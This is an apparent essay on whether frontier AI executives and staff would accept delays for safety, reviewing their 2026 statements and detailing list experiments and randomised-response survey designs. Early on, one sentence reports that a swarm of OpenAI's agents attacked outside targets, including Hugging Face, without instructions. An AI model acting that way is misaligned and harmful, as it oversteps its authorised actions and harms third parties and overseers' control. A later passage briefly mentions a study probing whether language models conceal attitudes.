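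People whose job is to promote responsible AI have an obvious reason to blame deadlines, and both studies predate the current competition between frontier companies. Still, they suggest a good interview question: what happened the last time somebody raised a concern in the week before a launch? The answer would describe an event instead of a value, and a second employee could confirm or contradict it. A study of how staff at frontier companies answered this question in 2025 or 2026 would be valuable, but none seems to be public.

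There also seems to be no sound public survey that anonymously asks a known sample of frontier-company staff how much delay they would accept. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* has grown to 1,386 signatories, but it can't replace such a survey because a petition counts only its supporters. A company could survey its own staff, but they would then be answering to their employer, whose disapproval they have most reason to fear.

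Executive surveys also don't show whether AI developers would trade safety for speed. They mostly cover managers at companies that buy AI, and are often run for consultancies that sell advice about it. A bank executive who wants stricter rules for AI developers would lose little if they were adopted. A useful survey would have to report answers from executives at AI developers separately from those of their customers, and publish its sponsor, sampling method and exact wording. No public survey of executives or staff at frontier AI companies seems to meet this standard.

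### What leaders said in 2026

Without surveys of executives, the best record of their views is their public statements. Executives know that investors, job applicants, regulators and rivals will all hear them. These statements are more informative when they include a commitment that others can check.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how to control stronger ones. He had changed his mind about the present for two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without instructions to do so, attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed a plan with three steps:

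1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would match it. Giving evaluators access is a risk for a company because they could embarrass it or reveal a broken promise. But access doesn't by itself delay anything, and Amodei left the steps that would slow development to industry-wide and international agreement.

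Dario Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, gives two waiting periods, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to impose a similar wait on every frontier company, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Taken at face value, these figures mean he favours a wait about four to six times as long when competitors have to wait as well.

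Anthropic's offer of 14 days is unusually close to a public statement of D(r), the longest acceptable delay, but the company might accept a longer one. The restriction is also narrow, because Anthropic can still sell the new model and use older models for research during those two weeks. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so 14 days can't be the limit of what the company will do alone.

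Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if we were six model generations away from losing control, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider public deliberation, according to a report quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay.

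We can't tell how much an executive values safety from the length of delay they would accept unless we also know how much risk they think the delay would remove. An executive might think that if their company delayed alone, a less careful competitor would take the lead and almost no risk would be removed. That executive could refuse a long delay and still care a great deal about safety. The same refusal looks much worse from an executive who thinks the delay would remove a lot of risk.

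Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Faisal also quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

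That commitment takes effect only if someone concludes that a particular system would mean giving up human control, even though its wording sounds unconditional and the sacrifice it describes is enormous. A company could keep its word for years without delaying any release, by concluding each time that people were still in control.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for such promises. It asks for a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the company has either used or tested in front of independent observers. It says a company that has never stopped anything should admit it instead of describing its procedures. Amodei's waiting period includes a number, and the embedded evaluators might be able to check it. The sentence about never building superintelligence contains none of the four.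 The paper also suggests asking whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued. Any chief executive could answer that question about unilateral willingness in public.

### Rival readings

Observers have interpreted the leaders' statements in at least four ways, and each leads us to expect something different.

| Reading | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Sincere concern | Costly steps taken alone; the same message in private and in public |
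| A wish for rules that burden rivals | Support for rules the company already meets; requests for legal protection in return |
| Marketing | Visible promises that cost little; lobbying that contradicts them |
| Readiness to slow only if others do | Small steps alone, larger ones with others; support for binding rules that also apply to the speaker |

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion that leaders want to use safety rules against competitors has some basis, since Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and a law requiring them would mainly burden companies that don't. But that motive is hard to square with part of Amodei's November proposal. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter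 rules in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. A company seeking comfortable rules would normally want the opposite on both points.

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) bluntly treats Anthropic's warnings as marketing, writing that the company already has a marketing department, "called 'existential risk.'" Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, but allows that the concern may be genuine. The timing is weak evidence of motive. The September essay came after the attack on Hugging Face and before the share sale, so an executive might have published it then out of either sincere concern or calculation.

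Amodei describes safety as a commercial asset. In the second essay, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may cite safety to fit in, giving the other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. If so, ordinary job interviews produce social desirability bias, and companies act on the biased answers.

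Lobbying is a better test than timing, because it shows what a company asks for when a specific rule is proposed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, saying that technology companies have a long history of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what they say. His example was OpenAI, which he said had tried to water down or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states that would have made outside audits compulsory. Days later, Altman promised to let in independent evaluators voluntarily. A company could consistently support outside scrutiny and oppose a badly written bill, so we would need to know which amendments OpenAI asked for. A company that objects to every binding version of a practice it has adopted voluntarily probably wants to remain free to stop.

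The strongest evidence of sincerity comes from people whose remarks embarrass their employers. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Neither remark seems useful as marketing. But both men were writing about danger, and in these remarks neither said how long a delay he would accept.

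The leaders' proposals best fit a willingness to slow down only if others do, because they offer modest steps alone and larger ones together. But executives can claim this willingness without ever having to act on it if the others never agree, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the industry that "we can't pause" because China won't. Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. A national waiting period would be a more revealing test than a treaty, because Congress could pass one. If a bill required every US company to wait 90 days, an executive who was really willing to slow down together with rivals should support it in private, accept its enforcement and not lobby for exceptions.

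### What the law makes it safe to say

Executives' statements about pace can also be used in court. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

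Whatever its merits, the lawsuit makes it risky for executives to say they would slow down if competitors did. A researcher would like to hear an executive say "We would wait six months if Google did", but a plaintiff could present that as an invitation to collude. "We will wait two weeks regardless" is much safer to say. If executives now talk only about what their own companies will do, we shouldn't conclude that they have lost interest in slowing down together.

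US courts generally protect companies from antitrust liability when they ask the government for a law, even if competitors ask together. Executives who would put safety ahead of speed if their competitors did therefore have a legal reason to call for regulation instead of making competitors an offer. Such a call is partly a way to say they would act if competitors did, though critics may see it as an attempt to pass responsibility to the government.

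Securities law affects statements about danger more than statements about pace. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in 2026, must disclose the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if it conceals an important risk, but listing one that never materialises does it little harm, so lawyers list many risks. The risk disclosures in Anthropic's securities filing are therefore weak evidence of what its executives fear. A warning that safety work might delay a product would protect the company whether or not it ever intended to delay one. The same law discourages executives from promising investors a sacrifice that the company might not make.

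The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, also opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The inquiry could discourage executives from exaggerating their company's safeguards, because the agency could treat such claims as evidence of deception. It could also make them less willing to admit that the safeguards are poor, because an admission could be evidence that the company knew about a danger and kept selling its product.

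A cautious lawyer would let an executive say that AI is dangerous, that the company takes care and that Congress should act, but would probably cut any mention of how many months the company would wait or which competitors would have to wait too. An anonymous survey could ask for both details, but it would work only if executives believed that no court could obtain their answers.

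## List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them, but are never asked directly about the sensitive one. An employer or court that obtained the records would find a number such as 3, and usually couldn't tell from it what the respondent thought about the sensitive item. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation on surveying deviant behaviour, and political scientists now use it more than any other technique for sensitive questions. Its main drawback for studying AI practitioners is that it needs far more respondents than a direct question. Careless answers can also make a rare view look common.

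### From counts to a percentage

To use the method with the example item ("I would release a model before its safety tests were finished if a competitor were about to release"), a researcher needs some harmless statements that are true of some AI staff but not of others. These four would do:

- I would rather work at a small company than a large one.
- I do my best work before noon.
- I would rather read a paper than watch a talk about it.
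- I would move to another country for the right job.

The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Divide the respondents at random into a control group and a treatment group.
2. Show the control group the four harmless statements, and the treatment group the same four plus the example item, in random order.
3. Ask everybody how many of the statements are true of them, and tell them not to say which.
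4. Subtract the control group's average count from the treatment group's.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average. The example item adds one only to the counts of people who agree with it, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree. If the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.38, the difference is 0.28, so an estimated 28% would release early.

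All four harmless statements are about preferences, because an employer could look up facts such as whether a respondent has a doctorate or manages a team, and subtract them from that person's count.

The precision of the estimate depends on how much the counts vary. If s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the counts in the treatment and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in them, then

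standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

With two groups of equal size and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the standard error simplifies to 2/√n, where n is the total number of respondents. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. The table compares this margin with the margin for a direct question, assuming that 28% agree in both cases.

| Respondents | Margin, direct question | Margin, list experiment |
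| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | ±5.1 points | ±22.6 points |
| 1,386 (as many as signed *Pacing the Frontier*) | ±2.4 points | ±10.5 points |
| 2,778 (as many as answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey) | ±1.7 points | ±7.4 points |

With 300 respondents, the true share could be between about 5% and 51%, so the researcher couldn't tell whether early releasers were a small minority or half the sample.

List experiments are imprecise because only half the respondents see the sensitive item, and the harmless statements add noise to their answers. Using average values from past studies, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. A list experiment would therefore need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

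### How the count can mislead

The subtraction works only if people are randomly assigned to see the longer list, the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the other four, and nobody misreports the count.

Dropout can make the treatment and control groups no longer comparable, even when software assigns people to them at random. If cautious employees close the survey when they see the treatment group's statement about skipping safety tests, that group loses people whom the control group keeps.

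The example item may also change how people read the statements around it. Next to a sentence about beating a competitor, "I would rather work at a small company than a large one" could sound like a comment on the AI race. The length of the list can matter too. Someone who skims the page and picks a number near the middle might choose two out of four but three out of five, which looks exactly like agreeing with the extra statement. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan) describes experiments by Riambau and Ostwald in which the average count rose even though the extra statement was true of nobody in the sample.

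Respondents have a reason to lie if their true count is five, which reveals that they would release early, or zero, which reveals that they wouldn't. Suppose 50% of AI staff would prefer a small company, 45% work best before noon, 70% would rather read the paper and 45% would move abroad, which produces the control group's average of 2.10. If these preferences are unrelated, about 7% of staff agree with all four statements and 5% with none. Even if everyone in the 7% who would release early reported four instead of five, the estimate would fall only from 28% to 26%.

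Loyalty to an employer could bias the results more. The list hides each person's answer, but an employee who worries that a high overall estimate would embarrass the company can still leave the sensitive item out of the count.

Some respondents also give up the privacy the list offers. Kao and Lust's *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying* reports that respondents in three countries revealed their answers to individual statements more than half the time. An online survey that accepts only a number would prevent this.

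Careless answers are harder to deal with. Suppose a share c of respondents pick any available number at random. They average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so they contribute a difference of 0.5 whatever they think about early releases. If the true share is π and everyone else answers honestly, then

expected estimate = (1 − c)π + 0.5c

If 10% of respondents are willing to release early and one respondent in five answers carelessly, the list experiment's estimate is 18%. A researcher whose direct question had correctly found 10% would wrongly conclude that another 8% of respondents had hidden their willingness. The error shrinks as the true share approaches 50%, and above 50% the estimate is too low.

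An and Liu derive the same formula and a more general one for cases where the longer list makes people more careless. They also test the assumptions of list experiments in five recently published articles and find violations in most of the applications.

### Repairs and what they cost

A placebo item is a statement that is true of nobody. For AI staff, it could be "I have worked with Alan Turing", who died in 1954. If adding the placebo to the four harmless statements raises the average count, the cause must be carelessness or the length of the list. The researcher can also put the placebo on the control group's list so that both groups see five statements. People who answer at random then average 2.5 in both groups and don't affect the difference between them. In the example with one careless respondent in five, the estimate would be 8% instead of 18%, much closer to the true 10%.

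The counts vary less when the harmless statements rarely apply to the same person. The researcher could replace the statement about moving abroad with "I do my best work late at night". If 45% agree with it, and none of them also work best before noon, the variance of the harmless count falls by about 42%, from 0.96 to 0.55.

That precision reduces respondents' privacy, because the noise that makes the estimate less precise also hides their individual answers. Nobody can now truthfully agree with more than three harmless statements, and about 32% of people agree with exactly three. Any early releaser among them has to report four, and somebody who notices that the two statements about working hours conflict can work out that a person who reports four is an early releaser. If everyone agreed with exactly two harmless statements, a count of three would expose every early releaser.

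A double list experiment uses two lists of harmless statements. Half the respondents see the sensitive item on list A and the other half see it on list B, so everybody provides information about it. For each list, the researcher calculates the difference in the mean number of statements chosen with and without the sensitive item, then averages the two differences. This works best if people who agree with many statements on list A also agree with many on list B, because each person is in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other, so their general tendency to agree cancels out. The design roughly halves the variance compared with a single list.

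Another option is to ask the sensitive question directly as well. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, take everyone who admits to the behaviour at their word and use the list only for people who deny it:

estimated share = A + (1 − A)d

Here A is the share who admit it directly, and d is the difference in average counts among those who deny it. If 20% admit they would release early and the difference among the other 80% is 0.10, the combined estimate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%.

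Aronow and colleagues tried this technique on 1,014 people recruited online, using five topics. It reduced the variance by between 14% and 67%. The reductions were largest on topics where more than 40% of respondents said yes when asked directly, such as developing nuclear power. On the two topics chosen for their sensitivity, only about one in ten said yes, and the reductions were between 14% and 20%. So the technique helps least when people are reluctant to admit something, which is the usual reason for running a list experiment.

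The direct question also allows a check on the method. Among people who openly say they would release early, the treatment group's average count should be exactly one higher than the control group's. If it isn't, some assumption has failed. The order of the questions matters, though, because when respondents saw the lists first, seeing the sensitive item changed some of their later direct answers, by 13 points for a question about watching CNN. Aronow and colleagues therefore recommend randomising the order. They advise against asking directly if an admission would endanger the respondent, and an employee who fears dismissal might reasonably object to the direct question for the same reason.

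| Repair | Reduction in variance | Margin with 300 respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | ±23 points |
| Better choice of harmless statements | 40–55% | ±15 to ±18 points |
| Double list | About 50% | ±16 points |
| Adding a direct question | 14–67% | ±13 to ±21 points |

The reductions for better statements and double lists come from Blair and colleagues' review. If the two reductions multiplied, the margin of error would fall to about ±11 points, which is still twice that of a direct question.

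### What the method has found

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. They compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same subjects and treated the gap between the two results as an estimate of how much people misreport.

| Subject | Expected error | Average error | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | 14 points | 21 |
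| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | 8 points | 13 |
| Vote buying | Understated | 8 points | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | 7 points | 10 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | 1 point | 12 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | 4 points in the opposite direction | 9 |
| Everything people were expected to understate | Understated | 3.5 points | 196 |
| Everything people were expected to overstate | Overstated | 12 points | 68 |

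The averages for voting and for both kinds of prejudice could be zero, given their margins of error.

Practitioners would probably understate their willingness to release early, so 3.5 points is one starting point for guessing the bias. That is probably too low for company staff, because the errors are largest where people fear that a government could learn their answers and punish them. An employer could also do both, though the only punishment available to it is dismissal. A bias of 5 to 15 points seems plausible for staff at frontier companies, with a smaller one for academics. Errors also vary widely around the averages. For things people were expected to understate, Blair and colleagues' estimates imply that the error in a new study could be anything from 26 points in the expected direction to 19 in the other.

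Many of the studies were too small to improve on a direct question. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list of corrections to the review, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents can be expected to be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. The threshold is 3.9 points with 2,000 respondents and, by the same formula, about 10 points with 300. By this standard, a direct question would probably have been more accurate in 98 of the 264 studies.

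Proving that people misreport takes even more respondents. With a sample of 1,000, the bias has to exceed 16 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. So a small list experiment that finds no difference from a direct question is weak evidence that respondents were honest.

The review also shares a weakness with most of the studies in it, because it compares two survey methods without knowing the true answer. If people lie about the count as readily as they lie to a direct question, both methods will give the same estimate, however much people lie.

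### Checks against the truth

An election result can show the true answer to a sensitive survey question. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment to the state constitution declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had found only 44% of likely voters against it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro telephoned people who had voted, according to official records. They chose 19 counties where opposition to the amendment was higher than expected from support for the Republican candidate for governor, because many people there might want to hide how they had voted. In those counties, 65.3% had voted no.

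When asked directly, only 30.5% of respondents said they had voted no, while 45.4% said yes and most of the rest didn't know or refused to answer. Among those who said yes or no, the "no" share was 40%, which was 25 points too low. In the list experiment, the control group's list included voting for the governor and paying union dues, and the treatment group's list added voting yes on the amendment. The average count was 1.544 in the control group and 2.106 in the treatment group, which implies that 56.2% voted yes and 43.8% voted no.

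The list experiment therefore removed only about 4 points of a 25-point error, and its margin of error (31% to 57%) didn't include the true figure. A statistical model that used the same responses more efficiently did somewhat better. After weighting, its average error across counties was 15 points, compared with 24 for the direct question. The other two indirect methods in the study, including randomised response, came much closer to the truth.

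The counts in Mississippi also failed a standard test. Anyone who agrees with all five statements on the longer list also agrees with all four on the shorter one, so the share of the treatment group reporting five shouldn't exceed the share of the control group reporting four. But 5% of the treatment group reported five, and only 2% of the control group reported four. Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

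Of the 166 published list experiments for which Blair and colleagues had enough information, 160 pass this test. However, researchers may not publish experiments that fail, and a list can pass and still give wrong answers.

Kuhn and Vivyan checked list experiments against official voting records, using surveys in New Zealand and London after the 2017 general elections. The sensitive item was not having voted. Non-voters were no more truthful on the lists than in their direct answers. Both lists still appeared to have persuaded people to be honest, because they produced higher estimates of non-voting than the direct questions and passed the standard tests. The estimates rose because the lists wrongly attributed non-voting to people who had voted, as we would expect if some respondents answered carelessly. Overall, both lists were significantly less accurate than the direct questions.

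An earlier study in Kenya had suggested that the list format itself could be the problem. *(Mis)Measuring Sensitive Attitudes with the List Experiment* (Kramon and Weghorst, 2019) attributes this to the extra effort of answering long and complicated lists. According to Kuhn and Vivyan, the researchers tested this by asking people how many of several plainly harmless statements were true, and also asking about each statement directly. Nobody had a reason to lie, yet the two totals differed in 60% of cases, and more often among people who had trouble with reading or arithmetic.

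Respondents in New Zealand and London made errors even though both samples were relatively well educated. In London at least, much of the error seems to have come from people not making the effort. AI staff are able to add up to five, but an engineer who answers a survey between meetings could easily fail to make the effort too.

### When staff feel opposite pressures

If safety staff hide their impatience and product staff hide their caution, the two errors can cancel out. In the earlier example, 40% of each group would release early, but when asked directly, 20% of the safety staff and 60% of the product staff said they would. The table adds the results that a list experiment would give if it worked perfectly.

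| Group | True share | Direct question | List experiment | Apparent bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff | 40% | 20% | 40% | −20 points |
| Product staff | 40% | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| Whole company, half of it safety staff | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Whole company, one-fifth of it safety staff | 40% | 52% | 40% | +12 points |

In the evenly divided company, the two methods give the same estimate, so the researcher concludes that people answered honestly, although 20% of safety staff and 20% of product staff gave false answers. In the company with fewer safety staff, the researcher would conclude that employees exaggerate their willingness to release early, although the safety team understates its willingness.

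Opposite pressures also interfere with the repairs. The combined estimate assumes that everyone who admits to the behaviour is telling the truth, but in the evenly divided company a quarter of them are cautious product staff who only pretend they would release early. Among the 60% who deny that they would release early, one in six actually would. The combined estimate is therefore 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/6 = 50%, ten points too high, while the simple difference in average counts gives the correct 40%.

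The check on people who openly say they would release early is misleading for the same reason. Among them, the average count should be one higher for those whose list includes the item. Here it is only 0.75 higher, because the pretenders don't count the item when the list hides their individual answers. A researcher might discard the list experiment as a failure when the false answers were the ones given to the direct question.

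Hatz and Randahl found the same problems in simulated surveys of 2,000 people. Once the group with the opposite pressure made up about a quarter of the sample, the check consistently reported a failure. It did not detect the milder case in which only one group found the item sensitive. No test identifies opposite pressures specifically, so researchers have to anticipate them. Hatz and Randahl suggest registering the expected differences before the survey, running the checks separately for each group, and preferring the simple difference in average counts if the groups may feel opposite pressures. They also suggest wording the item so that at least one group doesn't find it sensitive.

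The most important division among AI practitioners is between those who work on safety and those who work on products or on making models more capable. The next most important divisions are between company staff and academics, and between people who help decide on releases and people who don't. It may also be necessary to separate companies that advertise their caution from companies that advertise their speed.

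Splitting the sample into groups, however, leaves fewer respondents in each. A researcher would need roughly 800 safety staff to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point bias in the safety team. Blair and colleagues show that even with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if their true shares differ by more than 20 points. A researcher who can make only one split should probably compare safety staff with everyone else, and recruit far more safety staff than their share of the company would suggest.

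### Could it work for AI practitioners?

There seems to be no public list experiment on AI practitioners, or on technology workers more generally. The nearest examples cover either AI or the workplace, but not both. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses a double list experiment on participants in online studies. Its lists hid individual answers well, since only about 1% of those who saw the sensitive item reported the maximum count.

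Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone (2022), in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*, ran a double list experiment on workplace attitudes with a representative sample of Americans, using statements such as "I would be comfortable having a transgender manager at work." Direct questions understated negative attitudes by 6 to 7 points. This supports the guess that people distort their answers about work by a moderate amount, although these respondents were answering university researchers, not their employers.

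In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) used list experiments to test whether language models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI approve of things like torture without saying so when asked a direct yes-or-no question. The results are not evidence of whether the people who build the models would trade safety for speed.

A list experiment on practitioners would be most useful in a large survey like AI Impacts', where a margin of about 7 points might be enough to reveal a serious bias. But most respondents to such surveys are academics, who have less reason to hide their views than the staff of frontier companies do. There are fewer company staff to survey, and with 300 of them, a single list would be worth using only if the researcher expected a direct question to be wrong by more than about 10 points. The method is useless for chief executives because there are too few to divide into groups.

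Even a precise estimate for the example item wouldn't be enough to determine D(r), the longest delay a person would accept for a given reduction in risk. The researcher could replace that item with statements that specify both the delay and the reduction in risk, such as "I would delay a release by three months to halve the risk of a serious cyberattack, even if a competitor released first." Measuring how agreement falls as the delay grows would require a separate treatment group for each length of delay. Four lengths and one control group would divide 2,778 respondents into groups of about 556, with a margin of error of roughly ±12 points for each delay. The results could show whether most practitioners or hardly any would accept a one-year delay, but they couldn't reliably distinguish support for a three-month delay from slightly lower support for a four-month one.

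## Randomised response and the crosswise model

Half the respondents in a list experiment never see the sensitive item, which is one reason the method needs a large sample. Randomised response shows everyone the item and randomly scrambles their answers, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent would release early. With 300 respondents, its margin of error is about half that of a single list. However, respondents have to follow odd instructions and believe that these protect them, and several tests suggest that many do neither.

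### Warner's spinner

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed that respondents use a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. For the example item, the spinner would choose between a statement and its opposite:

- With probability p, "I would release a model before its safety tests were finished if a competitor were about to release."
- With probability 1 − p, "I would not release a model before its safety tests were finished, even if a competitor were about to release."

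The respondent says "yes" if the statement the spinner landed on is true of them and "no" if it isn't, but never reveals which statement it was.

Let π be the true share of people who would release early. They say "yes" whenever the spinner picks the original statement, which has probability p. Everybody else says "yes" whenever it picks the opposite, which has probability 1 − p. The expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

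λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

The researcher sets p and observes λ, so π is the only unknown. If p were 0.5, the denominator would be zero, because both kinds of people would say "yes" half the time and the answers would carry no information.

The observed λ has the usual variance of a proportion, λ(1 − λ)/n for n respondents. Dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies the error, so the variance of the estimate is

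λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²] = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²]

The term π(1 − π)/n on the right-hand side is the variance the estimate would have if everyone answered a direct question truthfully, and the rest is the variance added by the spinner.

Suppose p is 0.75 and 120 of 300 staff say "yes". Then λ is 0.40, and the estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 30%. The standard error is √(0.24/300)/0.5, or 5.7 points, giving a margin of error of about ±11 points. A direct question would have a margin of ±5 points, because the spinner accounts for 78% of the estimate's variance.

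### Coins and birthdays

In the forced-response version, chance sometimes dictates the answer. Each respondent could toss two coins in private and follow these rules:

- Two heads: answer "yes", whatever the truth.
- Two tails: answer "no", whatever the truth.
- One head and one tail: answer the example item truthfully.

If a is the probability of a forced "yes" and b the probability of a forced "no", then π = (λ − a)/(1 − a − b). With two coins, a and b are both 0.25, so 40% "yes" again gives an estimate of 30%. An early releaser says "yes" with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25, as with Warner's spinner at p = 0.75, so the precision and privacy are also the same. The task is easier because respondents consider only one statement, but a quarter of those who wouldn't release early have to falsely answer "yes".

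The crosswise model avoids this by pairing the example item with a harmless question, such as "Was your mother born in January, February or March?" Respondents say only whether their answers to the two questions are the same (both "yes" or both "no") or different. An early releaser whose mother was born in June answers "different", and so does a cautious colleague whose mother was born in February.

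Warner's formula still works if p is the probability of a "yes" to the harmless question, here about 0.25, and λ is the share of people who answer "same". If 60% do, the estimate is (0.60 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.50 − 1) = 30%. The added privacy makes the estimate less precise than one from a direct question, especially when the sensitive answer is rare. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, calculate that if the true share is 10%, a crosswise question with p = 0.25 has 9.3 times the variance of a direct question. At a true share of 30%, the ratio is about 4.6.

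The crosswise model is easy to use in an online survey because the respondent's birthday supplies the randomness, so no spinner or coins are needed. Neither answer sounds like an admission, so respondents have no obviously safe option. However, "same" is the safer answer, because 75% of early releasers will answer "different", compared with 25% of everyone else. A machine learning researcher could work this out in a minute.

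Using birthdays also carries a risk, because a colleague who knows when a respondent's mother was born can work out the respondent's answer. It would be safer to ask respondents to think of an acquaintance, without naming them, and use the first digit of that person's house number, since an employer couldn't know whose house they had in mind. First digits aren't evenly distributed, but their frequencies are predictable, with a digit from 1 to 5 coming up about 78% of the time.

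### A privacy guarantee that AI researchers may recognise

Many AI researchers know a mathematical definition of privacy called differential privacy, which puts a limit on how much anyone can learn about a person from the data that person provides. In a survey like this one, the limit is a number ε such that no answer is more than e^ε times as likely from an early releaser as from anybody else, or the other way round. With Warner's spinner, early releasers say "yes" with probability p and others with probability 1 − p (taking p above 0.5), so

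ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.75, the differential privacy parameter ε for Warner's design is ln 3, or about 1.1. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) treats Warner's design as a special case of a family in which people with and without the sensitive trait can have different chances of reporting truthfully.

The survey team never learns a respondent's true answer, so it can't leak that answer to an employer or hand it over to a court. For staff at companies facing lawsuits and government inquiries, this guarantee is much better than a promise of confidentiality.

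A suspicious manager can still learn something from an answer despite the guarantee. If the manager initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an employee would release early, a "yes" triples the odds and raises that estimate to 56%. The table shows how the 56% figure changes with p, along with the margin of error for 300 respondents when the true share is 30%.

| p | ε | Chance that someone who says "yes" would release early | Margin of error |
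| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (direct question) | No limit | 100% | ±5 points |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 79% | ±7 points |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 56% | ±11 points |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | ±28 points |

People who understand the guarantee may not trust the survey more. They would know that a "yes" proves nothing, but also that it nearly doubles the manager's suspicion. The protection also weakens with repetition. If an employee says "yes" this year and again next year after a fresh spin, the manager's estimate rises to 79%. They would also be right to distrust a coin that the survey's web page tosses for them, since the page could record the result, so a survey of engineers should let them use their own coins.

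Evidence from the general public gives little reason to expect that understanding the method makes people answer more honestly. Walzenbach and Hinz note that earlier studies of the crosswise model had trouble linking education or comprehension to more truthful answers. In their own survey of residents of the German town of Konstanz, people who had answered crosswise questions in previous years did no better than newcomers. On jaywalking, which direct answers suggest nearly everybody has done, one version of the question produced an estimate of 94% among newcomers and only 77% among experienced respondents. Walzenbach and Hinz suspect that the strange format makes people worry about a privacy problem they hadn't noticed. AI researchers are more used to working with probabilities and might react differently, but someone would have to test that.

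### Does the privacy make people honest?

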